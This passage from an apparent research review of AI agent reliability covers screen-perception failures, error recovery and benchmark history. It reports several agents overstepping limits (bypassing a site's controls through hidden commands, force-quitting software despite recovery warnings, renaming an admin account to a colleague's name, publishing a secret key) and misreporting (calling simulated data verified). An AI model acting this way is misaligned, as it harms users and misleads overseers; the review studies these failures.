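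That evidence is weaker than it looks. XLANG Lab counted a task as easy if five models averaged more than 70% of the credit, and two of the five, Qwen 3.7-Plus and MiniMax M3, were far behind the others. If those two scored zero on a task, it would not count as easy even if the other three scored perfectly, because the average would be only 60%. The group of short tasks is also small, at most 25.

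XLANG Lab sorts the failures it saw into five kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing information | The agent fills in purchase orders but doesn't act on new chat messages that change the budget and the approved supplier |
| Acting too late | The agent clicks where a pop-up's close button used to be |
| Misunderstanding specialist material | A bracket modelled from an engineering drawing looks plausible but has the wrong dimensions |
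| Not checking or correcting | The agent submits an expense claim with wrong or missing details |
| Losing track | Details from the start of a long task are gone by the time the agent needs them |

In a separate count, GPT-5.5 labelled the runs of four models, including its own, and people checked the labels. GPT-5.5 misread or missed something on the screen in 20% of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 46%. GPT-5.5 stopped too early or without enough checking in 83% of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 80%. GPT-5.5's rate of visual errors was probably lower partly because it worked mainly through code and files. The labels overlap and don't identify the cause of each failure, but poor checking was clearly more common than visual errors.

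### Switches and dialog boxes

The best evidence on whether agents notice what is on the screen comes from *See, Think, Act* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which tests them on switches. It gives agents screenshots of phone settings and other apps, each with an instruction to turn something on or off. The agent should press the switch in half of the 8,184 test items; in the rest, the switch is already in the requested position, so the agent should leave it alone and report that the task is done.

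GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 40%. When a switch needed pressing, they almost always chose to press, but they hit it only about 20% of the time. Half the score comes from items where the switch should be left alone, so an overall score below 40% means they left it alone in fewer than about 60% of those items. Wu and colleagues found this bias towards pressing in every agent they tested.

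Two models had labelled the switches as on or off, and a manual check of 200 switches found that 91% of the labels were correct. Wrong labels can't explain scores this low, but they do make small differences between models unreliable. Qwen-2-VL-72B scored highest of the untrained models, at 66%, but it was also one of the labellers, which may have raised its score.

Telling agents to pay attention to the switch's position made little difference. Training them was much more effective. Wu and colleagues taught four open agents to read the current position, work out the desired one and compare the two before acting, and accuracy rose by more than 30%. Training also improved performance on jigsaws.

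More frequent screenshots wouldn't fix either error, because each item is a single still picture. Locating targets more accurately would fix one of them, and models have become much better at that. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this skill on crowded screens from professional software, OpenAI reports 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the switch test with a model released since September, so it isn't clear whether newer models still have the habit of pressing the switch.

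Dialog boxes cause similar trouble. *D-GARA* (2025) tested agents with and without everyday interruptions, and found that interruptions reduced success by more than 17.5% on average. The worst-affected agent in its published comparison, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, dropped from 59.9% to 27.0%, even though its developers had trained it specifically to operate screens. *RealGUINoise* (September 2026) tested seven agents and found that 42 kinds of visual, timing and other disturbance consistently reduced success and made unsafe behaviour more common.

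A dialog box that waits for an answer will still be there in the next screenshot, so slowness doesn't explain why an agent ignores it. In one OSWorld 2.0 run, an agent met an unexpected prompt in the office program LibreOffice. It repeatedly force-quit the program and ignored its warnings about recovering documents, despite having plenty of chances to see the problem.

### The pop-up that moves

An agent can correctly locate a button on the screen and still miss it because the button moves before the agent clicks. One OSWorld 2.0 task is to find the Paris hotel Le Meurice on a travel site and select the Deluxe Suite. A promotional pop-up drifts continuously around the results page, and the agent has to close it to reach the hotel. In the run that XLANG Lab illustrates, the pop-up is at the upper right in the first screenshot. The agent locates the close button and clicks, but by then the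 pop-up has moved. It is at the lower left in the next screenshot and at the middle right in the one after that, and the agent still hasn't managed to click the button.

Suppose the button is 40 pixels wide and moves sideways at 50 pixels a second. A click aimed at its centre will hit only if it lands within 0.4 seconds of the screenshot. If the gap is 6.5 seconds, the button will have moved 325 pixels.

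Taking screenshots more often would not be enough here. If the model takes six seconds to decide, the screenshot it relies on is at least six seconds old when it clicks, even if it receives ten a second. It could use several screenshots to estimate the pop-up's speed and aim ahead, but only if the pop-up moves predictably. Otherwise it needs a much faster way to react, such as a small program that finds the button and clicks it at once.

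*OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that no amount of extra reasoning can make up for the delay. Two models still got past the pop-up. Claude Opus 4.7 dealt with it and went on to the booking. GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found hidden commands for opening the hotel and the checkout, and sent them directly instead of using the page's controls. It received full marks, although most users would not want an agent to work around a website this way.

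Such workarounds make scores on time-sensitive tasks hard to interpret. The test has only six tasks with a continuously changing screen, and GPT-5.5 completed half of them, far above its 13% overall. But it passed one of them, a running and jumping game in the Chrome browser, by adding a script that monitored the picture and pressed the keys faster than the model could.

An agent can be too slow to click a moving button and still finish whole tasks faster than people. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task on the offline set, compared with a median of 1.6 hours for people on the full test.

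### Would watching all the time help?

Su and colleagues tested a more general remedy called NightWatch, which adds a very small second model that watches the screen while the main model thinks. The second model answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared, whether the target is still there and whether the page has finished loading. Simple rules then interrupt the main model, end a pause early or cancel a stale click, their term for one that suited the screenshot but no longer suits the screen when the harness carries it out.

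On 100 OSWorld tasks, NightWatch cut the time spent on everything other than reasoning by 33%, but success barely changed, rising from 66.3% to 68.0%. On 49 web tasks where the screen changes by itself, success with the larger of two main models rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, a gain of about two tasks. Stale screens evidently waste a lot of time but cause few of the failures in ordinary desktop work. Cancelling late clicks alone also wouldn't let NightWatch solve the moving pop-up, because each new attempt would start with the same delay.

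*Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (2026) describes software that helped far more. It saves key images from between the screenshots, transcribes sound and keeps written notes of what happened. It raised success by 17 to 48 points on 100 browser tasks involving content such as video, animations and spoken instructions. Without it, the agents lacked this information altogether, because a screenshot doesn't record sound or show what happened before it was taken, however well the model reads it.

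Observing the screen more often therefore helps most when something important appears only briefly. Quickly checking the screen again just before a click helps when the target has moved or the page has changed. The remaining timing errors come from the model's delay. *OS-Omni* (2026), a November test across several kinds of device, still lists acting before a page has loaded among the common errors of agents that rely on screenshots. Pausing longer before acting would prevent that error without extra screenshots.

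### Faults that agents notice and leave

XLANG Lab found that agents sometimes notice a problem without changing their plan. More screenshots don't help in those cases. In the expenses task, the agent reads the rules for account codes, compares the receipts with the bank charges and submits the claim, but the claim can still have wrong fields and missing documents.

In the clearest case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and upload the code to a shared repository. At step 36 it printed a file containing login details, called them credentials and dismissed them as "not relevant". At step 56 it opened a program with a secret key written into the code, and treated the key only as something the program needed in order to run. At step 391 it checked that the upload was complete. The repository included the file with the key. The run still received full marks for the visible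 task, because a separate safety check recorded the leak.

The agent had read the screen correctly, and nothing important had changed between looking and acting. It failed to connect what it saw at step 36 with what it was about to publish more than 300 steps later. A person who knew the code would be shared could make that connection in seconds, although people also leak keys.

Agents sometimes make such connections. In a student visa application, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that a bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme required $18,000. It stopped before the final signature and asked the user for a new certificate. When one arrived, it noticed that the file was in a hidden folder and had the same account number and dates as the old one, and it asked again before going on. In weaker runs of the same task, agents submitted the application without the missing evidence.

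## Can agents recover from a simple mistake?

To recover from a mistake, an agent has to notice it, find the cause, undo the damage and avoid repeating it. Some agents on OSWorld 2.0 noticed a fault and carried on, completing only the first of these steps. Agents can fail at any step, sometimes over an error that a person could fix in seconds.

### A failure at each stage

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs of coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. One agent, running GPT-5, had to build a website inside a code repository. Its command to move into the repository's folder failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked. It wrote the whole site in the wrong folder and saw no error until step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository. Printing the name of the current folder would have revealed the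 mistake at step 2.

Another agent in the same study noticed an error but misread its cause. It had to create a shared folder and first tried using "sudo", a program for running commands as an administrator. The error message, "sudo: not found", meant only that the program wasn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission and created the folder somewhere else. The administrator account owned the files the agent created, so the agent was evidently already running as the administrator and didn't need sudo.

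*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent got stuck because it never reversed two mistakes. The agent, working in a simulated software company, had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting, until the run ended after 22 minutes. Of the 98 actions it took, only the renaming and the message to the wrong person did the damage.

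The last stage is to avoid repeating the mistake. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent that repeated a failed click on part of a page over several steps.

### What repair is worth

Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps, and any error it doesn't repair ruins the task. If it repairs none, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If it repairs nine in ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and the chance rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

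Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula for an agent that never corrects itself. Adding repair to it gives the number of steps, n, that an agent survives half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e(1 − r))

Here e is the error rate per step and r is the share of errors the agent repairs. If e is 1%, n is about 69 without repair and about 690 when the agent repairs nine errors in ten. Lowering e to 0.1% without any repair would have the same effect.

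In practice, agents fix fewer than nine in ten of their errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in records of agents using computers and websites, and checked whether the agent later fixed each one without help. The last column below applies the formula to their results, assuming the same 1% error rate throughout.

| Agent | Errors repaired | Steps survived half the time |
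|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, web tasks | 32.8% | 103 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OSWorld | 45.6% | 127 |
| Kimi K2.5, OSWorld | 60.9% | 177 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, OSWorld | 65.9% | 203 |

The difference between the two Claude models, released about seven months apart, remains when the comparison includes only tasks on which all three OSWorld agents made errors. The web result is less comparable because it comes from a different model and harness. Most repairs were quick, with a median of two steps on OSWorld and three on the web, but the slowest took 78 steps.

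The formula is only a guide, because not every error in practice makes the agent fail the task. Agents that repaired none of their errors still completed the task 21% of the time, and agents that repaired all of them completed it only 60% of the time.

### Does a constant failure rate fit?

The constant risk of failure per minute that Toby Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* follows the same arithmetic, with minutes of human time in place of steps. The chance of success is then

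p = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the task's human time and h is the 50% horizon, which acts like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a one in four chance of finishing Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord found that this curve matched METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. But it implies an 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues measured a gap of four to six times. It also fits the human results badly. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the human results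 may mix people of different ability.

A constant failure rate doesn't by itself show that agents recover poorly, though Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that they do. An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors throughout a task also fails at a constant but lower rate. By Ord's formula, an agent with a 27-hour horizon makes one fatal error per 39 hours of human work on average, so it must either make very few errors or repair nearly all of them. Repair matters even for weaker models, since 71% of the successful runs in *Failure as a Process* included at least one error that the agent fixed.

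Ord withdrew the idea of a constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A more flexible curve has a parameter, k, that equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is lower if the rate falls during the task. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. But as Zhao showed, we can't tell from METR's curves whether the risk of failure changes within a task.

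Zhao therefore used repeated runs to look for such a change. If the rate were constant, passing a one-hour task twice in a row would be as likely as passing a two-hour task once. For the leading models in METR's data, passing a one-hour task twice was typically about as likely as passing a task of 1.3 or 1.4 hours once. This suggests that the risk of failure rises during a task. But the evidence is fragile. In METR's newer data, the effect was no longer clear for any leading model when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The effect could also mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Ord's first proposal remains a useful rule of thumb, and the repeated runs don't suggest that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

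### Errors that breed errors

The risk might rise partly because a model's own mistakes stay in the text it reads before its next step. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list of many common words, each with a number. On each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller ones, got through 15 turns without an error less than half the time.

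The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Even large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history, got steadily worse as the share of errors rose. This is probably because models learn in training to continue a text in the same pattern, and a text full of errors tends to continue with more errors.

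Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering resisted the effect completely, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models that don't reason first, deleting the history also helped, but telling them to check their work fixed the problem only partly. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a model kept count when it only had to add one to a written counter, although keeping a running total had failed, so the amount of work in each step matters too.

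The effect also occurs in tasks other than sums. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that just after a command failed, agents running small models were often most likely to run it again. According to *Pigeonholing* (2026), earlier errors can mislead even models that were initially very confident of the right answer.

On screen tasks, errors also become harder to repair the longer they go uncorrected. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started agents partway through runs that had already gone wrong, either right after the error or up to five steps later. They recorded whether the agent recognised the error at once and whether it completed the task.

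| Agent | Recognised the error | Completed, right after the error | Completed, five steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.9% | 23.4% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 29.1% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 45.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 55.1% | 33.5% |

Jedi-7B is a small model that specialises in locating things on a screen. Pairing GPT-5.1 with it barely changed how often GPT-5.1 recognised an error, but more than doubled how often it then succeeded. Much of GPT-5.1's trouble therefore came from carrying out the remaining steps, including the repair.

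### Where longer runs break

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, from November 2026, traces errors through 95 failed multi-agent runs. The fatal error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 68 of the runs, the agents saw or wrote something that contradicted the error before the run ended, but they acted on it in only seven. In 19 of the 68, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued anyway. One of these agents noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated but still reported the gyms as verified.

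Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. Returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs, because in most of the others the plan or the instructions were already wrong.

The finding that no response worked is weak evidence of how often agents recover, because the study includes only failed runs and follows the error that caused each failure. A successful repair would usually have kept a run out of the sample. Agents did fix other errors during these runs. Claude labeled the runs, and no human checked its labels. Some failures also weren't the agents' fault. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, Magentic-One, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those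 the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had given.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, from April 2026, lengthened tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together. Across more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, success rates held steady or fell slowly at first as tasks got longer, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after very little lengthening on web tasks, and later on operating-system and database tasks.

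A constant error rate doesn't predict such a drop. If a robot could move one block 95% of the time, it should manage three moves in a row 86% of the time, but the paper describes robots that move one block reliably and fail completely at three. Early mistakes could contribute to this by making later ones more likely. The extra planning and memory that a combined task requires could also contribute, and the researchers attribute much of the drop to them. The number of steps at which agents start to fail also depends on the kind of work, so a single per-step error rate can't describe an agent across domains.

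### Practice without improvement

Agents show some sign of learning from their mistakes within a single run. After repairing one error, the agents studied by Duan and colleagues repaired 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of other types. Learning may not be the reason, however, because a type of error that an agent has already repaired once is probably easy to repair.

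Fixes often don't last when an agent starts the same task again. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) reports results for 185 earlier mistakes. The percentages imply that an ordinary agent fixed 42 of them on a new attempt, but only 22 of those fixes held on the next attempt and 18 on the one after. A method that saves a lesson from each fix raised these figures to 52, 40 and 35. Some of the fixes that didn't last may have passed by chance.

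The longest test of this kind is in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card game, up to 30 times in a row. Epoch AI gave them the rules, a list of the cards and a map, encouraged them to take notes, and told them that only the last fifth of the games would count. The models' scores stayed far below an expert's 20 out of 21 and didn't improve.

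The models kept making two mistakes. Opponents in the game wear down the player's cards, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1 cards a round this way, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The models also kept choosing similar decks, although the choice of deck can double the achievable score and they could use most of the games to experiment. A guide written by an experienced player raised their scores by 2 to 3.5 points, and a later, more explicit version helped more. The models were evidently better at using good advice than at working it out themselves.

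One game takes a person two to four hours, and mastering it can take dozens of games, so this isn't a failure on a short task. Epoch AI also hasn't measured how quickly new players improve. In this test, the models didn't learn from up to 30 attempts at an unfamiliar game, even though their time horizons on software ran to many hours.

### Do error messages and tests explain the difference?

Recovery is easier at every stage in software tasks. A failed command usually prints a message, a test shows whether a fix worked, and version control can restore an earlier copy of the code. Time horizons reflect this, because an agent that breaks a program still passes if it repairs the program before finishing. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that GPT-4 tended to repeat its mistakes, while newer models adapted to theirs but still struggled when the task gave no clear feedback.

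Without feedback, an agent may have no way to discover a mistake. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reference in a scientific paper. A real reference and an invented one can look identical on the page, and only a search of the literature can tell them apart. Similarly, when the coding agent failed to change folders, its screen was blank, just as it would have been if the command had worked. Thinking longer about the blank screen would not have helped the agent, but running one more command would have.

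But clear feedback isn't enough for an agent to recover. In *Failure as a Process*, visible signs of error were about as common in failed runs (72%) as in successful ones (74%). Before the point after which no run recovered, agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. Harder tasks may explain part of that gap. But the agent misread the message about sudo even though it was explicit, and on OSWorld 2.0 poor checking was more common than misreading the screen.

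Practice is the other likely explanation. Developers can use tests that show whether code works to reward successful repairs in training, so software offers agents both better feedback and more practice. Training can also help outside software. Bu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 800,000 examples of screen work that included recoveries from errors. Its success rate right after an error rose from 5.1% to 43.5%, though some of that gain must come from better general skill with screens.

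Researchers could separate the effects of feedback and practice by giving the same agents the same software tasks with the error messages hidden. None of these studies did this, and none measured how well models released since September 2026 correct their mistakes.

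## How long do such failures last once they are known?

Failures on plainly worded trick questions have the longest public record of any failures on short tasks. Gary Marcus has published such questions since GPT-2, and others have rerun them on later models.

### Marcus's questions, 2020 to 2025

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, January 2020), Marcus gave GPT-2 the beginnings of sentences that a child could finish. GPT-2 put the total at five when one trophy joined two others on a table, and wrote that someone who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. It scored about 20.6% on his small benchmark, and Marcus concluded that it was time to consider different approaches to AI. That August, he and Ernest Davis published a similar critique of GPT-3 in MIT Technology Review, based on 157 tests. GPT-3 failed 70 of them and gave flawed answers to another 16.

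In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and six that the original GPT-3 had failed. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he counted five to seven of the nine answers as right, and four and a half of the six. He also tried a similar prompt each time, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied by rerunning their whole set. The newer model got 50% right, compared with 45% in 2020, and it failed some questions that the old one had passed. They pointed out that retesting only past failures can reveal improvement but not deterioration. This is a strong objection to the result on the six GPT-3 prompts. A model with an even chance of passing each prompt would pass at least four of six past failures about a third of the time without having improved.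 The objection is weaker for the GPT-2 prompts, because a model that was right 20.6% of the time would pass five or more of nine only about 2% of the time.

GPT-4 answered all 15 of these prompts correctly, as well as a couple that the tester had reworded, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*. It was released in March 2023, 38 months after Marcus's essay on GPT-2 and 31 months after the critique of GPT-3.

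The writer Benjamin Todd tallied this history in February 2025, in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*. By his account, GPT-3 solved most of the GPT-2 problems after two years, and GPT-4 solved most of the GPT-3 problems a year later. The second interval is too short, since the critique of GPT-3 dates from August 2020. Todd's main point concerns newer failures. Marcus had asked the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o, for a table of US states, and it left some out. He had also found errors when he asked for the number of vowels in the names of Canadian provinces. Todd gave o1 the same requests, with US states in place of the provinces, and saw none of these errors. o1 was already available to anyone with a $20 subscription when Marcus published the failures.

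### Counting letters

Tasks involving letters are hard for models partly because software cuts the text into tokens, which are often several letters long, and passes the model a number for each one. To count the r's in "strawberry", a model has to have learned how its tokens are spelled.

Commenters on *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* discussed GPT-4's mistakes with the position of words and letters. One reported that GPT-4 misidentified the third word of a sentence but correctly gave the third digit of the third three-digit prime (the 7 in 107), so it could evidently count to three. Another found that GPT-4 had become able to pick out the nth word or letter from the start of a sentence, but not from the end.

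A model that reasons before answering can spell the word out and count one letter at a time, and a line of Python gives the exact answer. Neither method changes how the model processes text, so it can still fail related questions, such as the exact-repetition puzzles in Blind-Spots-Bench.

### The car wash

On 15 February 2026 Kévin, a user of the social network Mastodon, told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

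Four days later the AI company Opper published a much larger test, which Wunderlich describes in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model answered ten times. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, said drive every time, and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% said drive, so those five models were already doing better than people in the week the question spread. Other models went on failing. In *I Want to Wash My Car*, Opper's later poll of 35 models, 22 said walk and 12 said drive.

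A right answer can also be a habit. A model that always recommends driving would pass, so Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested whether the answer changes when the reason for it disappears. If the errand is to buy a gift card at the car wash, the car can stay at home. They scored models by

S = p₁ − p₀

where p₁ is how often the model chooses the more demanding option, such as driving, when the task requires it, and p₀ is how often it chooses that option when the task doesn't. A model that always says drive scores 100% on the original question but has an S of 0.

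On 100 such pairs, human raters had an S of 0.87. Ten models tested in July 2026 ranged from 0.41 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.88 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a real requirement, but it chose the demanding option 18% of the time when nothing required it, compared with 10% for people. The human score is somewhat inflated because the same ratings determined which pairs stayed in the test.

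Many of these models still made mistakes on new questions of the car-wash type. When something had to be present at the destination, the models chose correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they correctly chose to drive only 46% of the time on average. But two of the ten models made almost no such errors.

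An experiment on seven open models suggests why models get the car wash question wrong. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each model preferred walking. The preference weakened with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Needing the car only strengthened the preference for driving by a roughly constant amount across distances. Distance would have made no difference to a model that treated the car as essential. Six of the seven models recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

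*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,145 questions to produce many failures of this sort. Each question assumes something impossible, such as lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, and surrounds it with irrelevant numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, avoiding the mistake 54.8% of the time. The questions were adversarially selected, so the score doesn't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Models that had accepted an impossible request often stated the relevant fact correctly when asked about it without the surrounding task.

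None of these car-wash tests includes a model released since September 2026.

### The record so far

The table lists the failures that have a known date and a score to compare. A failure ends when a model first reaches the human score. Marcus's questions have no human score, so that failure ends when a model stops making the reported errors. Human times are medians, except for BabyVision's, which is the most time that children had per question on average.

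| Failure | Published | Human time and score | First model score | Latest score found | Months until matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus's GPT-2 prompts | January 2020 | none | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9, GPT-4, 2023 | 38 |
| Marcus and Davis's GPT-3 prompts | August 2020 | none | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6, GPT-4, 2023 | 31 |
| Desktop tasks (OSWorld) | April 2024 | 2 minutes, 72.4% | 12.2% | 90.2%, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, August 2026 | 23 |
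| Vowels in place names | February 2025 | none | errors, GPT-4o | no errors seen, o1, February 2025 | 0 |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | March 2025 | 2.2 minutes, 62% | 3%, o3 | 92.5%, GPT-5.6, July 2026 | at most 16 |
| Clocks (ClockBench) | 2025 | untimed, 89.1% | 13.3% | 39.4%, Qwen3-VL 235B, by November 2025 | not yet matched |
| Ordering four pieces of a picture | 2025 | untimed, 94% | 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro | no later score | not yet matched |
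| Children's picture puzzles (BabyVision) | January 2026 | 2.25 minutes, 94.1% | 49.7%, Gemini 3 Pro | 90.5%, Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | not yet matched |
| Car wash | February 2026 | untimed, 71.5% | 0 of 4 | 10 of 10, five models, February 2026 | 0 |
| Games without instructions (ARC-AGI-3) | March 2026 | 7.4 minutes, 42% of games finished | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 6 |
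| Counting stacked objects (Spatial-IQ) | 2026 | untimed, 82.1% | 17.7%, Qwen3.5-27B | 62.6%, Qwen2.5-VL-32B after training, 2026 | not yet matched |

"Not yet matched" means only that we found no model score that matches the human one. None of those four rows includes a result from a model released since September 2026, so newer models may already have matched people on some of these tasks. The comparison with people is also inexact for OSWorld, whose tasks changed after the human test, and for ARC-AGI-3, which scores models on how few actions they take.

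Failures seem to end faster than they used to, but the dates exaggerate this. A failure published in 2026 can be counted as over only if it lasted less than a year, while one from 2020 has had almost seven years to end. In the two failures listed as lasting zero time, critics had tested popular products when better models already passed. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) found in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that models have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to matching it within one to two years. That estimate is biased in a similar way because it leaves out the gaps that remain open.

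### What made the failures end?

General improvement should help a model with both new and published questions, but training on the published examples may not help with new ones. Marcus raised this possibility in 2022, and when GPT-4 came out he complained that nobody outside OpenAI could explain its successes or predict its failures without knowing what was in its training data. Rewording a question only partly checks for this, because a developer may have trained the model on many questions of the same kind.

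A better check is to write many variants, keep them private, and use them to test models from before and after the failure ended. If scores rise only on the published questions, the newer model has probably learned those examples. If scores also rise on the private variants but not on tests of unrelated skills, the likelier cause is training on that kind of task. Such training can produce a narrow skill, as with the jigsaw model that mostly failed once the pieces had straight edges. Gains across many unrelated tasks suggest general improvement.

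Testing a model without a tool shows whether its success depends on that tool. Claude Fable 5 had access to Python when it got its BabyVision score, and nobody seems to have published its score without Python. However, a model with access to a tool may not use it. When Davis and Aaronson (2023) gave GPT-4 a calculation service and a code interpreter, it often answered without calling them.

Running the same model under two conditions can show the effect of a harness or a prompt, as in OpenAI's test of two settings on ARC-AGI-3. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials with a short prompt that structured its reasoning. When the same instructions were inside a longer prompt from a commercial product, it was right in at most 30% of trials.

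Ordinary users rarely have such control. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks put the question to chat apps between March and May 2026. GPT-5.5 answered "walk" with its reasoning mode off and "drive" with it on. DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May, after an update, but chorrocks could not tell whether the developer had targeted the question. A new Mistral model did worse than its predecessor. He scored only the first answer in each chat, so chance may explain some of the changes.

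### How long does it take to find the next one?

Alexander argued in 2022 that lists of AI failures are poor guides to what AI can't do, because AI succeeds at the listed tasks within a few years. The argument came with a caveat about ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matched keywords. A programmer could have fixed its faults one by one, and critics would still have been right that it understood nothing. Later success on the listed tasks shows that they were poor examples of a limit, but there could still be a limit that they failed to capture.

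Marcus defended the opposite reading in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022). He accepted that the models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, but maintained that they still lacked a working model of the world. As evidence that new failures were easy to find, he cited one that Davis had recently found on his first attempt. Davis asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and it reasoned step by step to an answer of nine months. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many more failures in a day with GPT-4, though perhaps fewer per attempt and with longer prompts. Five months after GPT-4's release, Arkoudas published 21 new problems in *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) to support the claim in its title.

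If the first reading is right, it should take longer with each generation of models to find a question that people answer easily and the best models fail. If Marcus is right, such questions should remain quick to find, and the failures should keep coming from the same areas, such as physical and causal reasoning.

A critic can't distinguish between them by searching for a day. If a model fails 20% of new easy questions, a critic needs five attempts on average to find a failure. If it fails 1%, the average is 100. At one question a minute, a critic working for eight hours would still have a 99% chance of finding a failure at the 1% rate. Marcus could therefore find a failure every day while the failure rate fell twentyfold. Critics would need to report how many questions they tried, as Davis and Marcus did in 2020 and 2022, and to write new questions for each generation of models by the same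 method.

The tester who gave GPT-4 the old prompts proposed settling the dispute another way, by having Marcus write questions that GPT-4 failed and that GPT-5 would mostly fail too. Marcus's view predicts that such questions exist. The closest available evidence is Li and colleagues' new car-wash questions, which partly support each side. Months after the original question had spread, the average model still failed about a quarter of the new questions, but the best models failed almost none.

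## Is competence one ability that task length can measure, or several?

If a single ability produced all of a model's results, the model's time horizon on software tasks would also roughly predict how well it can operate a computer screen, interpret a picture or drive a car. METR looked for such a link in July 2025 by estimating horizons on nine benchmarks, most of them built by other researchers.

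### Horizons outside METR's suite

METR relied almost entirely on scores that others had published. For each benchmark, it needed results for many leading models and an estimate of how long the tasks take people. If results were available for each task or difficulty level, METR could fit both the horizon and the slope. If only an overall percentage was available, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, as in its own suite, and found the horizon at which the curve would predict that percentage. On METR's own suite, this second method usually came within 25% of the first.

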